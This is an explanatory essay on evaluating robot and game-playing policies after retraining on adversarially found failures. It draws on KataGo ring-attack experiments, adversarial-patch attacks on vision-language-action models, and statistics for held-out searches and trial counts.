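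KataGo's developer made the first repair in December 2022, when he began starting some of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. These made up 0.08% of games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The repaired program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned that adversary against the repaired program, which brought its win rate back up to 92%. The fine-tuning used 8% as much compute as the defence, and the new strategy was only a slight variant of the old one.

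A later repair followed the same pattern. Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries against KataGo's December 2023 version. One used another ring attack. The other used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the new trick's win rate from 91% to zero at 512 visits.

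The retraining almost completely fixed KataGo's weakness to these known attacks. But Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned an older adversary against the May 2024 version, and the adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The fine-tuning took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained the victim (the defended copy of KataGo) against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the updated victim. The victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary skill.

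They then played every adversary against every victim and put the win rates in a matrix. This simplified version shows who usually won when the victim had a moderate amount of search.

| | Adversary 0 | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim 0 (original KataGo) | Adversary | Adversary | Adversary |
| Victim 1 (trained against adversary 0) | Victim | Adversary | Adversary |
| Victim 2 (then trained against adversary 1) | Victim | Victim | Adversary |

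The cells below the diagonal show tests on old failures. Each victim beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, so these cells alone would make every round look like a success. The diagonal shows the results of a new search against the latest victim, where the adversary usually won.

The exceptions were the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight, which did poorly against their own victims at 16 visits or more. If the experiment had ended after round eight, the eighth victim might have looked robust. But the ninth adversary beat all the earlier victims, so Tseng and colleagues think the weaker adversaries had got stuck in training. A search can therefore fail because it is weak, even when the policy is not robust.

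They also trained two validation adversaries against the final victim without using any intermediate victims. One started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack, and it still learned a ring attack. The table gives the adversaries' win rates by the amount of search the victim used.

| Victim | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
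|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | Original | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Fine-tuned against it | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Validation, from the early version | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | Validation, from the original | 91% | 5% | – |

The defence helped when the victim searched heavily. At 4,096 visits, the validation adversaries almost always lost. Attacks also took more compute as the victim searched more. The first validation adversary needed slightly more than four times the compute to do as well against a victim with 1,024 visits as it had against one with 256, largely because each game took more compute. There was little sign of a gain at low search, since this adversary learned to beat the victim at 256 visits sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended program.

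An attack could exceed the 4% and 5%. The ninth adversary won far more often at the same setting, and the original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

The first validation adversary took 1,401 GPU-days to train, about 21% of the compute that the defence and its adversaries added. That is less than 5% of the victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days, but 21,681 of those had gone into teaching KataGo to play Go before the defence began. Within the nine rounds, training the adversaries to find attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the victims to resist them.

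The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The final victim lost 66% of its games against the version of KataGo it had started from when both used 4,096 visits.

The most discouraging result is that the attacks had to change so little. All nine adversaries used rings, which varied in size, location and the stones inside them. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks can beat them all, but the victims didn't learn the general rule.

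The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of building up from small neighbourhoods. A fine-tuned adversary still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests a hybrid of the two designs against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. They suggest that the weakness may come from training a program only against copies of itself, rather than from the network's design.

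### The same mistake with image classifiers

Researchers had already seen many defences of image classifiers fail in this way. An attack on a classifier usually follows the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the error. A defence can make the gradient useless, so that the standard attack fails even though misleading images still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examines nine defences from one conference, finds that seven relied on this effect, and introduces attacks that get around it.

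The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks then rose from close to zero in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 defences they examined from leading conferences, though almost all had come with an adaptive test. Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

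Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. But it suggests a weakness in testing a retrained policy with a new search. Rerunning the same search is automatic, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each defence needs its own attack. They also found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training often misses the model's errors, the model won't resist a stronger attack.

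Most scenario searches for robots don't use gradients, so uninformative gradients in the policy don't hinder them. Some, such as RoboMD and FATE-VLA, rely on a learned model that predicts where the policy will fail. This model has to be refitted to the retrained policy's attempts. Otherwise the new search will concentrate on places where the old policy failed, and may find few failures even if the retrained policy still fails elsewhere.

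### Robot studies that search again

Few robot studies repeat the search after retraining. Goel and colleagues report no second search for plug shapes, and the studies by Zhao, Srikanth, Majumdar and their colleagues report none for perturbations. Qi and colleagues come closer by collecting new failures from the updated policy in every round, but they find those failures in ordinary attempts rather than by adversarial search.

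The best numbers for a VLA come from attacks on its camera images. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, optimise a square patch covering about 5% of the image to change the output of the VLA's visual encoder as much as possible. Their defence retrains the encoder to give the same output with and without the patch. The patch keeps changing during this training and restarts from random noise every 1,000 steps, so the encoder can't memorise one pattern.

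Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, applied this defence to OpenVLA-OFT. They tested the retrained policy with the patches made for the original policy, then with new patches optimised against the retrained policy using the same number of steps. The table gives success rates with patches on both cameras, each measured over 500 attempts.

| LIBERO tasks | Original policy | Retrained, old patches | Retrained, new patches |
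|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 22.2% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Long | 10.0% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

On the Goal tasks, most of the gain remained under the new search. On the Long tasks, the gain was 75.2 points against the old patches and 33.8 against the new ones, so testing only with the old patches would have made the improvement look more than twice as large. The retrained policy was still much more robust than the original. Even the new patches may understate its vulnerability, because Zhang and colleagues optimised the patches for the two cameras separately, and a joint search might have found a more damaging pair.

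Changing the attack mattered more. Zhang and colleagues also tested the defence on OpenVLA, an older model that, before retraining, failed every time under either of two patch attacks. After retraining, success rose to 60.4% on the Goal tasks and 27.6% on the Long tasks under the attack used in retraining, but only to 2.8% and 1.0% under the other attack, which targets the model's attention. Those patches were made for the original policy, so even this attack was not adaptive.

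Other results show better transfer between attacks. A different defence worked against both attacks, with success rates of 73.0% to 74.6% on the Goal tasks, although this defence and the attention attack come from the same earlier paper. Xu and colleagues' own retraining lowered OpenVLA's failure rate by an average of 34.2 percentage points under their attack, and by 19.1 and 36.0 points under two attacks developed by other researchers.

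The most encouraging result comes from a four-legged robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a walking controller that had performed well in a demanding underground robotics competition. Their adversary, also a learned policy, could add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation, alter its speed commands and push its feet with up to 15 newtons. The robot withstood each kind of disturbance alone but fell when any two were combined.

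Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the controller with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances, then trained new adversaries against it. The new adversaries failed in simulation and on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The controller also followed speed commands about as well as before. This is evidence of robustness, but they mention only one failed adversary training run and one larger attack. Each run tends to settle on a single strategy, so a few more runs might have found another weakness.

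A simpler experiment shows how much the limits on the search matter. Shi and colleagues first let an adversary push a robot with a basic controller sideways in only one direction. After fine-tuning the controller, they allowed pushes in both directions, and a new adversary made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing it the other way. They had left out the second direction deliberately, but engineers could leave a similar gap by accident.

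The strength of the search matters too. Four standard tests with random pushes never made the original basic controller fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary succeeded every time. Only three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics made it fall in the five minutes they each had.

### How far the Go result applies to robots

A Go adversary responds to every move and can spend a whole game steering its victim into a rare position. Most scenario searches set up the scene, such as the lamp and the cup, only once before the attempt begins, and they often have far fewer options. If a lamp has 20 colours and 20 brightness levels, engineers can test all 400 combinations, which leaves little for a new search to find. They can't test every possibility in Go, or in Zhao and colleagues' search, which has 25 numbers to set. Ten values for each would give $10^{25}$ scenarios. Adversaries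 that disturb the robot throughout an attempt, like those of Shi and colleagues and of Pinto and colleagues, are more like the Go adversary.

Physical limits can also make a robot's failure unavoidable. KataGo, by contrast, could have avoided its losses to ring attacks, because every such attack has a good reply. However good the retraining was, a new search may keep finding scenarios that no robot policy could handle. This is another reason to compare its results with those of the same search against the original policy.

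Other differences make the robot's problem harder. KataGo started with superhuman skill, could search further when a position was difficult, and had an exact simulator of its game. A manipulation policy usually has none of these advantages, and it has to handle changes in lighting, friction, object shape and the wording of instructions. A repair for one of these changes may not help with the others, and KataGo's defences failed to cover even the variations of a single attack.

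A robot in a factory usually has no opponent, though, so nobody is turning the lamp blue to make it fail. A new search can show that failures still exist, but not how often they will occur in use, so the Go adversary's return to a 92% win rate doesn't mean that a retrained robot will fail nearly as often as before. The Go result is much more relevant if someone may be trying to make the robot fail.

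The Go experiments therefore don't show that every repaired robot policy will fail under a new attack, and their compute ratios are specific to Go. But good results on old failures can hide a large remaining weakness in robot policies too, since Zhang and colleagues measured the same effect in a VLA. Their retrained policy still did far better than the original under new patches, a partial gain like that of the final Go victim, which became harder to beat when it searched more.

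## How to run a held-out search

A held-out search is an independent search that engineers design before retraining and keep separate from the training data. After retraining, they run it on both the original and the retrained policy. This lets them tell whether the retrained policy has become more robust or has only learned to pass the search that produced its training data.

Much of the method comes from research on image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask anyone proposing a defence to begin with a threat model, a statement of what the adversary wants, knows and may change. Without one, it may be impossible to prove the defence wrong by experiment. For a robot policy, the equivalent is the set of allowed scenarios plus a definition of failure. A search can refute the claim "The cup policy succeeds at least 80% of the time under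 every lamp setting" but not the claim "The cup policy is robust".

### The steps in order

1. Write down the claim, the scenarios it covers and the result that would refute it.
2. Reserve some perturbation types, a set of objects, a search procedure and a judge of failure. Nobody may use these to collect data, compare versions of the policy or decide when to stop training.
3. Run the original search and rerun each failure it reports. Sort the confirmed failures into groups, such as "cup on the left", and assign whole groups either to retraining or to the held-out set.
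4. Retrain the policy. Also retrain a control copy on the same amount of data from randomly chosen scenarios.
5. Choose the final version using a separate development set, then freeze it.
6. Test the original policy, the control and the retrained policy on found failures, held-out failures, nominal tasks and random draws from the conditions expected in use.
7. Run the renewed search and the independent search from scratch against each policy, several times and with the same budget. Rerun the failures they report.
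8. Report every result, including the searches that found nothing.
9. If any result influences further training, replace the reserved set before the next test.

*What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) gives an example of step 2 for VLAs. It keeps some table textures, lighting settings and distracting objects out of training, and draws the target object's position from different ranges in training and testing. A stricter version would never vary one of these factors, such as lighting, during training.

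In step 7, the adversary's settings can differ between the original and retrained policies even though the budget is the same. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, attacked six defended policies for simulated robots with 432 versions of one learned adversary, which differed only in their training settings. They picked out the strongest 5% against each policy and found little overlap between these sets. An adversary tuned on the original policy may therefore do badly against the retrained one just because its settings don't suit the new policy.

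Engineers should tune the search separately for each policy, choosing from the same list of settings, and count the tuning as part of the search budget. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 attackers per policy, which took about 8,300 CPU-hours for each simulated robot. Few teams could do that with a VLA. A shorter list of settings is a reasonable compromise if the team publishes it, since readers can then judge how hard the team tried.

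### What has to differ

A search can share six parts with the search that produced the training data. One is the parameterisation, which is the list of numbers or words that describes a scenario.

| Shared part | What both searches may miss | A change for the cup policy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Failures that this way of searching rarely reaches | Bayesian optimization instead of evolution |
| Parameterisation | Anything the numbers can't express | Camera position and cup shape as well as the lamp |
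| Objective | Failures that earn no reward, such as scenes with no successes at all | Reward for the lowest success rate |
| Proposing model | Scenes and wordings the model never suggests | A model from another family, or people |
| Simulator | Weaknesses hidden by errors in its physics or images | A second simulator or a real arm |
| Judge | Failures that it counts as successes | A scale under the tray, or a person watching videos |

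Xu and colleagues' results show how a held-out test can overstate robustness when it shares a parameterisation with training. Their retrained OpenVLA resisted patches from two attacks by other researchers, but it also failed 21.5 percentage points less often with unoptimised patches of random noise. Part of the gain probably came from learning to tolerate any square that covers part of the image, and all these tests used such a square.

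Q-DIG and ERT both use GPT-4o as the proposing model, which is a problem for a held-out search. A proposer or judge related to the policy could be worse. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes patches optimised only on the vision-language model from which the VLA was built. On one set of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 39.0% of the time with such a patch and 66.2% with a random one, so it had inherited weaknesses from that model. A judge built on the same model might inherit them and misread the same images that mislead the policy.

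Evidence on simulators comes mostly from driving. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), researchers replayed critical encounters between a car and a pedestrian in a second simulator. Of 164 encounters that had been critical in the first simulator without violating the safety limit, 100 were no longer critical in the second. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) recommends prioritizing failures on which two simulators agree, because agreement predicted failures on a digital twin of the vehicle better than either simulator did alone. For a robot, it makes sense to report separately the failures that only one simulator reproduces, because some of them may be real.

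Changing all six parts gives the strictest test but doesn't show which change mattered. If the independent search finds many failures and the renewed search finds few, engineers can restore the original parts one at a time until the failures disappear.

A held-out search must be good at finding failures as well as independent. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) tests one driving policy in five kinds of traffic. The policy crashed in 32.3% of scenes with traffic from the adversary used in its training, 30.0% and 26.7% with traffic from two other methods, 20.0% with traffic that followed simple rules, and 18.7% with replayed traffic. Testing only with the rule-following traffic would have made the policy look much safer.

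As a first check of how strong the independent search is, engineers can run it on the original policy. They can also plant a weakness, for instance by training a copy of the policy without any dim scenes, and see whether the search finds it. In Go, Tseng and colleagues' validation adversaries come closest to a held-out search.

### Scenes that fail by chance

Suppose the original policy succeeds 60% of the time in each of 1,000 scenes. It fails two attempts in a row with probability $0.4^2 = 16\%$, so a search that tries each scene twice will flag about 160 of them as failures, each with a measured success rate of zero. If the engineers then test the same policy once more in each flagged scene, it will succeed in about 60% of them, so about 96 scenes will appear repaired even though the policy hasn't changed.

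Real lists mix chance failures with serious ones. Suppose the search tries 900 scenes with a true success rate of 60% and 100 with a rate of 5%. It flags about 144 of the first kind and 90 of the second, and the unchanged policy would succeed in

$$\frac{144 \times 0.6 + 90 \times 0.05}{234} \approx 39\%$$

of new attempts on the list. If the retrained policy succeeds in 80%, the real gain is 41 percentage points, about half of what the search's own scores would suggest.

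More attempts per scene reduce the effect. If true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, scenes where the policy failed all $k$ attempts have an average true success rate of $1/(k+2)$. That is 25% after two failures, 17% after four and 10% after eight.

The remedy is to ignore the scores recorded during the search. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) covers searches that collect many different solutions from noisy evaluations. Researchers in this field typically re-evaluate each retained solution 50 times and calculate their results from the averages. They don't count these reruns towards the search budget, because the search doesn't use their results. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) also measures how far scores drop on re-evaluation, which indicates how reproducible a search's results are.

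Rerunning each scene ten times would remove most chance failures from a robot's list. A scene with a true success rate of 60% fails at least eight of ten attempts only 1.2% of the time. But because these reruns are used to choose the scenes, they can't also serve as the "before" measurement, and both policies have to be measured on fresh attempts.

Each fresh attempt should use a new random seed, the number that determines the simulator's and the policy's random choices. Even reusing a seed doesn't guarantee the same result. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists floating-point arithmetic, event scheduling and communication delays among the reasons that identical inputs can produce different outcomes. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of the scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator,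 were potentially inconsistent in this way.

### Controls

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Original policy, retested against its scores during the search | The selection effect |
| Retrained policy against the original, both freshly tested | The full effect of retraining |
| Retrained policy against the copy trained on random data | What the search added |
| Each nominal task, before and after | Ordinary skill lost or gained |

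The control copy should get the same number of new recordings as the retrained policy, from the same kind of demonstrator or planner, with the same mixing share and number of training steps. Failures found by a search are often harder to correct, so the same number of recordings may take more work to collect for the retrained policy. A team can match the number of recordings to test whether the search chose better scenarios, or match the total resources used to test whether the search was worth running. A team that can run only one of these comparisons should say which it ran.

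Training is random too, so if a team retrains only once, a lucky run can look like a better method. *RoboDojo* (2026), a manipulation benchmark, trains most policies with three random seeds and tests each resulting version 50 times per task. Repeating the retraining matters most for the comparison with random data, where the difference may be small.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, describes a good procedure for physical tests. The team divides the tests into bundles, and in each bundle every policy makes one attempt from the same starting condition, in random order, so changes in daylight affect all the policies about equally. The person running the test doesn't know which policy is in control, and restores the scene by matching the live camera view to a reference image. In simulation, the policies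 all face the same starting conditions, which are newly sampled rather than copied from training.

The team also checked its human judges. Other people rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts and disagreed with the original judgment of success in 2.31% of those. That error is small for most purposes, but it would matter for a policy that seldom fails. If a policy fails in 1% of attempts and the judge marks 2% of the successes as failures, about two thirds of the reported failures are false. Someone should therefore watch the video of every failure that counts against a nearly perfect policy.

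### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per unit of budget | Confirmed failing scenes per 100 attempts | Fifty shades of blue count as fifty |
| Cost to the first failure | Attempts before the first confirmed failure | Depends heavily on luck |
| Severity | Success in the worst scenes, and the damage done | Noisy with few reruns |
| Diversity | Number of failure groups represented | Depends on how people draw the groups |
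| Success on random draws | Share of successes in scenarios drawn from a stated distribution | Misses rare failures |

If a search finds no failures in 500 attempts, its number of attempts to the first failure is "more than 500". Leaving such runs out of the average would make a robust policy look less robust than it is.

Averages can hide severe failures. Suppose one policy succeeds 95% of the time in 95 scenes and never in the other five, and another succeeds 88% of the time in all 100. The first has the higher average, about 90%, but its success rate in the worst 5% of scenes is zero, compared with 88% for the second. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting this average over the worst cases, called conditional value at risk, along with the minimum. When they compared five policies under 432 attacks, the one with the best mean and median collapsed under some attacks, although another policy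 never did.

To measure the diversity of failures, Kanwal and colleagues divide the possible trajectories into bins and calculate the share of bins that failing attempts pass through. Engineers should choose these bins, or any other grouping, before they see the retrained policy's failures.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends combining attacks by taking the most damaging one for each image and averaging those results. If two attacks each mislead a classifier on a different half of the images, its accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but zero when the attacker can choose between them for each image. A robot team that runs several searches could do the same by reporting, for each task, the lowest confirmed success rate that any search found.

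### Why a search doesn't give a failure rate

With $q(s)$ again as the frequency of scenario $s$ in use, and $b(s)$ as the share of its attempts that the search spends on that scenario, the failure rate in use and the share of failures in the search are

$$\text{rate in use} = \sum_s q(s)\,(1-J(\pi,s)), \qquad \text{share of failures in the search} = \sum_s b(s)\,(1-J(\pi,s)).$$

Suppose the cup policy fails 90% of the time under strong blue light and 5% of the time otherwise, and one attempt in a thousand in normal use takes place under blue light. Its failure rate in use is about 5.1%. If a search spends 400 of its 500 attempts on blue light, about 73% of the 500 attempts would fail. If retraining then cuts the failure rate under blue light to 10%, only about 9% would fail when the same 500 tests are repeated, but the failure rate in use would only fall to about 5.0%.

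The way to estimate a rate is to draw scenarios at random from the conditions of use. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as its average result over independent draws from a distribution of real environments, and gives a confidence interval for that average.

Random draws can't replace the search, though. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A search might find one quickly, but it wouldn't show how rare the failure is.

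### How many trials

If a policy succeeds in all $n$ random trials, the highest failure rate $f$ still plausible at the 95% level satisfies $(1-f)^n = 0.05$, so $f \approx 3/n$. No failures in 300 trials therefore means the rate is probably below 1%. With 30 trials, it could still be almost 10%. This bound doesn't apply to a search that found nothing, because the search doesn't sample scenarios at random from those the robot meets in use.

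To tell two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, each policy needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

trials. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For 70% and 80%, the result is $7.84 \times 0.37 / 0.01 \approx 290$. Telling 90% from 95% takes about 430 trials, while telling 50% from 90% takes fewer than 20.

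Most robot studies use far fewer trials, usually 10 to 60 according to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025). Snyder, Hancock and colleagues tested two VLAs 100 times each at putting a carrot on a plate, and the success rates of 68% and 76% were too close to show which VLA was better. They also couldn't confirm that one VLA's drop from 68% to 59% with more distracting objects was real. They estimate that either comparison would need about 500 trials, close to what the formula gives. For a single policy with a success rate between 25% and 75%, their rule of thumb is an interval of $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, or 10 percentage points either way with 100 trials.

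Adding trials until the difference becomes significant isn't a legitimate shortcut, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false alarm. Sequential tests solve this by allowing for repeated looks from the start. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce one that also accepts partial credit. It begins with $X_0 = 1$ and updates after each pair of attempts:

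$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big[1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big].$$

Here $r$ is each policy's score from 0 to 1, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets using the earlier attempts. The new policy counts as better once $X$ reaches 20. If it is no better, the chance that $X$ reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5 for simplicity, $X$ grows by a factor of 1.5 when the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, halves when the reverse happens, and stays the same when they tie. Eight wins without a loss would be enough to conclude that the new policy is better, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$. On existing robot data, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size. Partial credit often helped, because two policies that rarely finish a task may still differ in how far they get.

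These calculations all assume independent trials, but the attempts within a search aren't independent, because each scenario depends on earlier results. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark in which each job starts from the state the last one left, recommends treating a whole run as one observation or allowing for the dependence between jobs. By the same reasoning, one complete search counts as one observation. With three searches per policy, a standard two-sided test that ranks the results can't reach the 5% level even if all three results for one policy are better than all three for the other, because a separation this complete, in either direction, would happen by chance 10% of the time. That probability falls to 2.9% with four searches per policy and 0.8% with five.

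Repeated attempts in one scene aren't independent either. If outcomes in the same scene have a correlation of 0.3, then 1,000 attempts, with 50 in each of 20 scenes, give about as much information as $1{,}000/(1 + 49 \times 0.3) \approx 64$ independent ones.

### Tests on shared robots

Few laboratories can supply new rooms, objects and judges for every test. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that could. A local evaluator makes up a task using the objects at hand, and two anonymous policies attempt it one after the other on the same robot from the same starting arrangement. Over 41 days, the network ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries and factories. Nguyen and colleagues have pledged 10,000 free hours to academic laboratories and partners.

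A team could enter its original and retrained policies as the two anonymous competitors. The tasks, objects and judges would then be independent of the training data. But this is closer to random testing than to a search, because nobody tries to find tasks that make a particular policy fail. The tasks may also be too hard to reveal a modest change, since no system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any task category. Scoring partial progress would help.

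The results also depend on which sites take part. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the policies separately in each. The two rankings agreed on about 85% of pairs of policies for two of the robots but only 59% for the SO-101, a low-cost arm. Chance would give 50%. The network's other track tests policies after training on 100 demonstrations per task, with 25 trials each, which is enough to detect a large repair but not a ten-point gain.

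O'Shei (2026) reports in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* that the partners plan to publish every attempt, including failures. These recordings could be valuable for training, but a policy trained on them needs a different test.

### When a reserved set wears out

Choosing a policy by its score on the reserved set can inflate that score, even if the set never enters the training data. Suppose a team makes ten retrained policies, all with a true success rate of 70%, and tests each 100 times on the reserved scenarios. The best of the ten will score about 77% on average, by luck. If the team picks that one and reports its score, it will overstate the policy's success rate by about seven points.

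*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* compares the final attack on a finished defence to evaluating a model on test data. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack that accounts for the change. For robots, a practical arrangement is to use one search for everyday development and reserve another for frozen policies. Once a result from the reserved search has influenced the policy, the team moves that search into everyday development and reserves a new one.

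The replacement has to contain new groups of scenarios. If the team has started training on shifted cameras, a fresh sample of camera shifts only tests new instances of a familiar type.

### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. A team's policy for handling cups fails under coloured light. The team's original search uses an evolutionary algorithm to vary the lamp and the cup's position in one simulator. Before retraining, the team reserves camera shifts, new cup shapes, a Bayesian optimizer, a second simulator, and a judge that checks the weight on the tray for an independent search. This search can also vary the lamp, so the team can see whether the fix for coloured light holds up. The team claims in writing that the retrained policy will succeed at least 80% of the time under every lamp setting and cup position.

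Each search gets 500 attempts and runs five times per policy. A scene counts as a failure if the policy fails at least eight of ten reruns. The table gives the median number of failing scenes for the searches and success rates for the other tests.

| Measurement | Original, retested | Retrained on random data | Retrained on found failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found failures | 12% | 48% | 91% |
| Held-out failures | 14% | 50% | 83% |
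| Renewed search | 64 scenes | 45 scenes | 12 scenes |
| Independent search | 38 scenes | 25 scenes | 36 scenes |
| 600 random draws from expected use | 82% | 88% | 85% |
| 600 nominal attempts | 95% | 95% | 92% |

The claim as written is false, because the renewed search still found 12 failures. The first three rows do suggest a successful repair. Success on held-out failures rose by 69 points, and random data alone would have given only 36 of those. The renewed search also found far fewer failures than before.

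The independent search found almost as many failures in the retrained policy as in the original. In the median run against the original policy, 21 of the 38 failures involved the lamp, 10 the camera and 7 the cup's shape. Against the retrained policy, the numbers were 4, 25 and 7. So retraining reduced lamp failures even when they were measured with a different optimizer, simulator and judge. Camera failures may have increased because retraining made the policy worse with a shifted camera, or because the search used more of its trials on the camera once changing the lamp rarely caused failures.

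A fixed test can distinguish between these explanations. The team draws 300 camera shifts at random and tests each policy once on every shift, under white light. The original policy succeeds in 74% of attempts and the retrained policy in 61%, a gap too large to be due to chance. Retraining has therefore replaced some of the failures caused by the lamp with failures caused by camera shifts.

On random draws, the three-point rise for the retrained policy could easily be chance, while the six-point rise for the copy trained on random data probably isn't. The three-point nominal loss is borderline, so the team should examine it task by task and run more trials.

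Which policy to use depends on the workplace. If the camera is bolted in place and the lamps change often, the policy retrained on found failures is the better choice. The copy trained on random data is safer if people sometimes knock the camera. The team could also add camera shifts to the next round of training, but camera position would then no longer be a reserved type, so the team would have to reserve something else before starting, such as tray height or wear on the gripper's pads.
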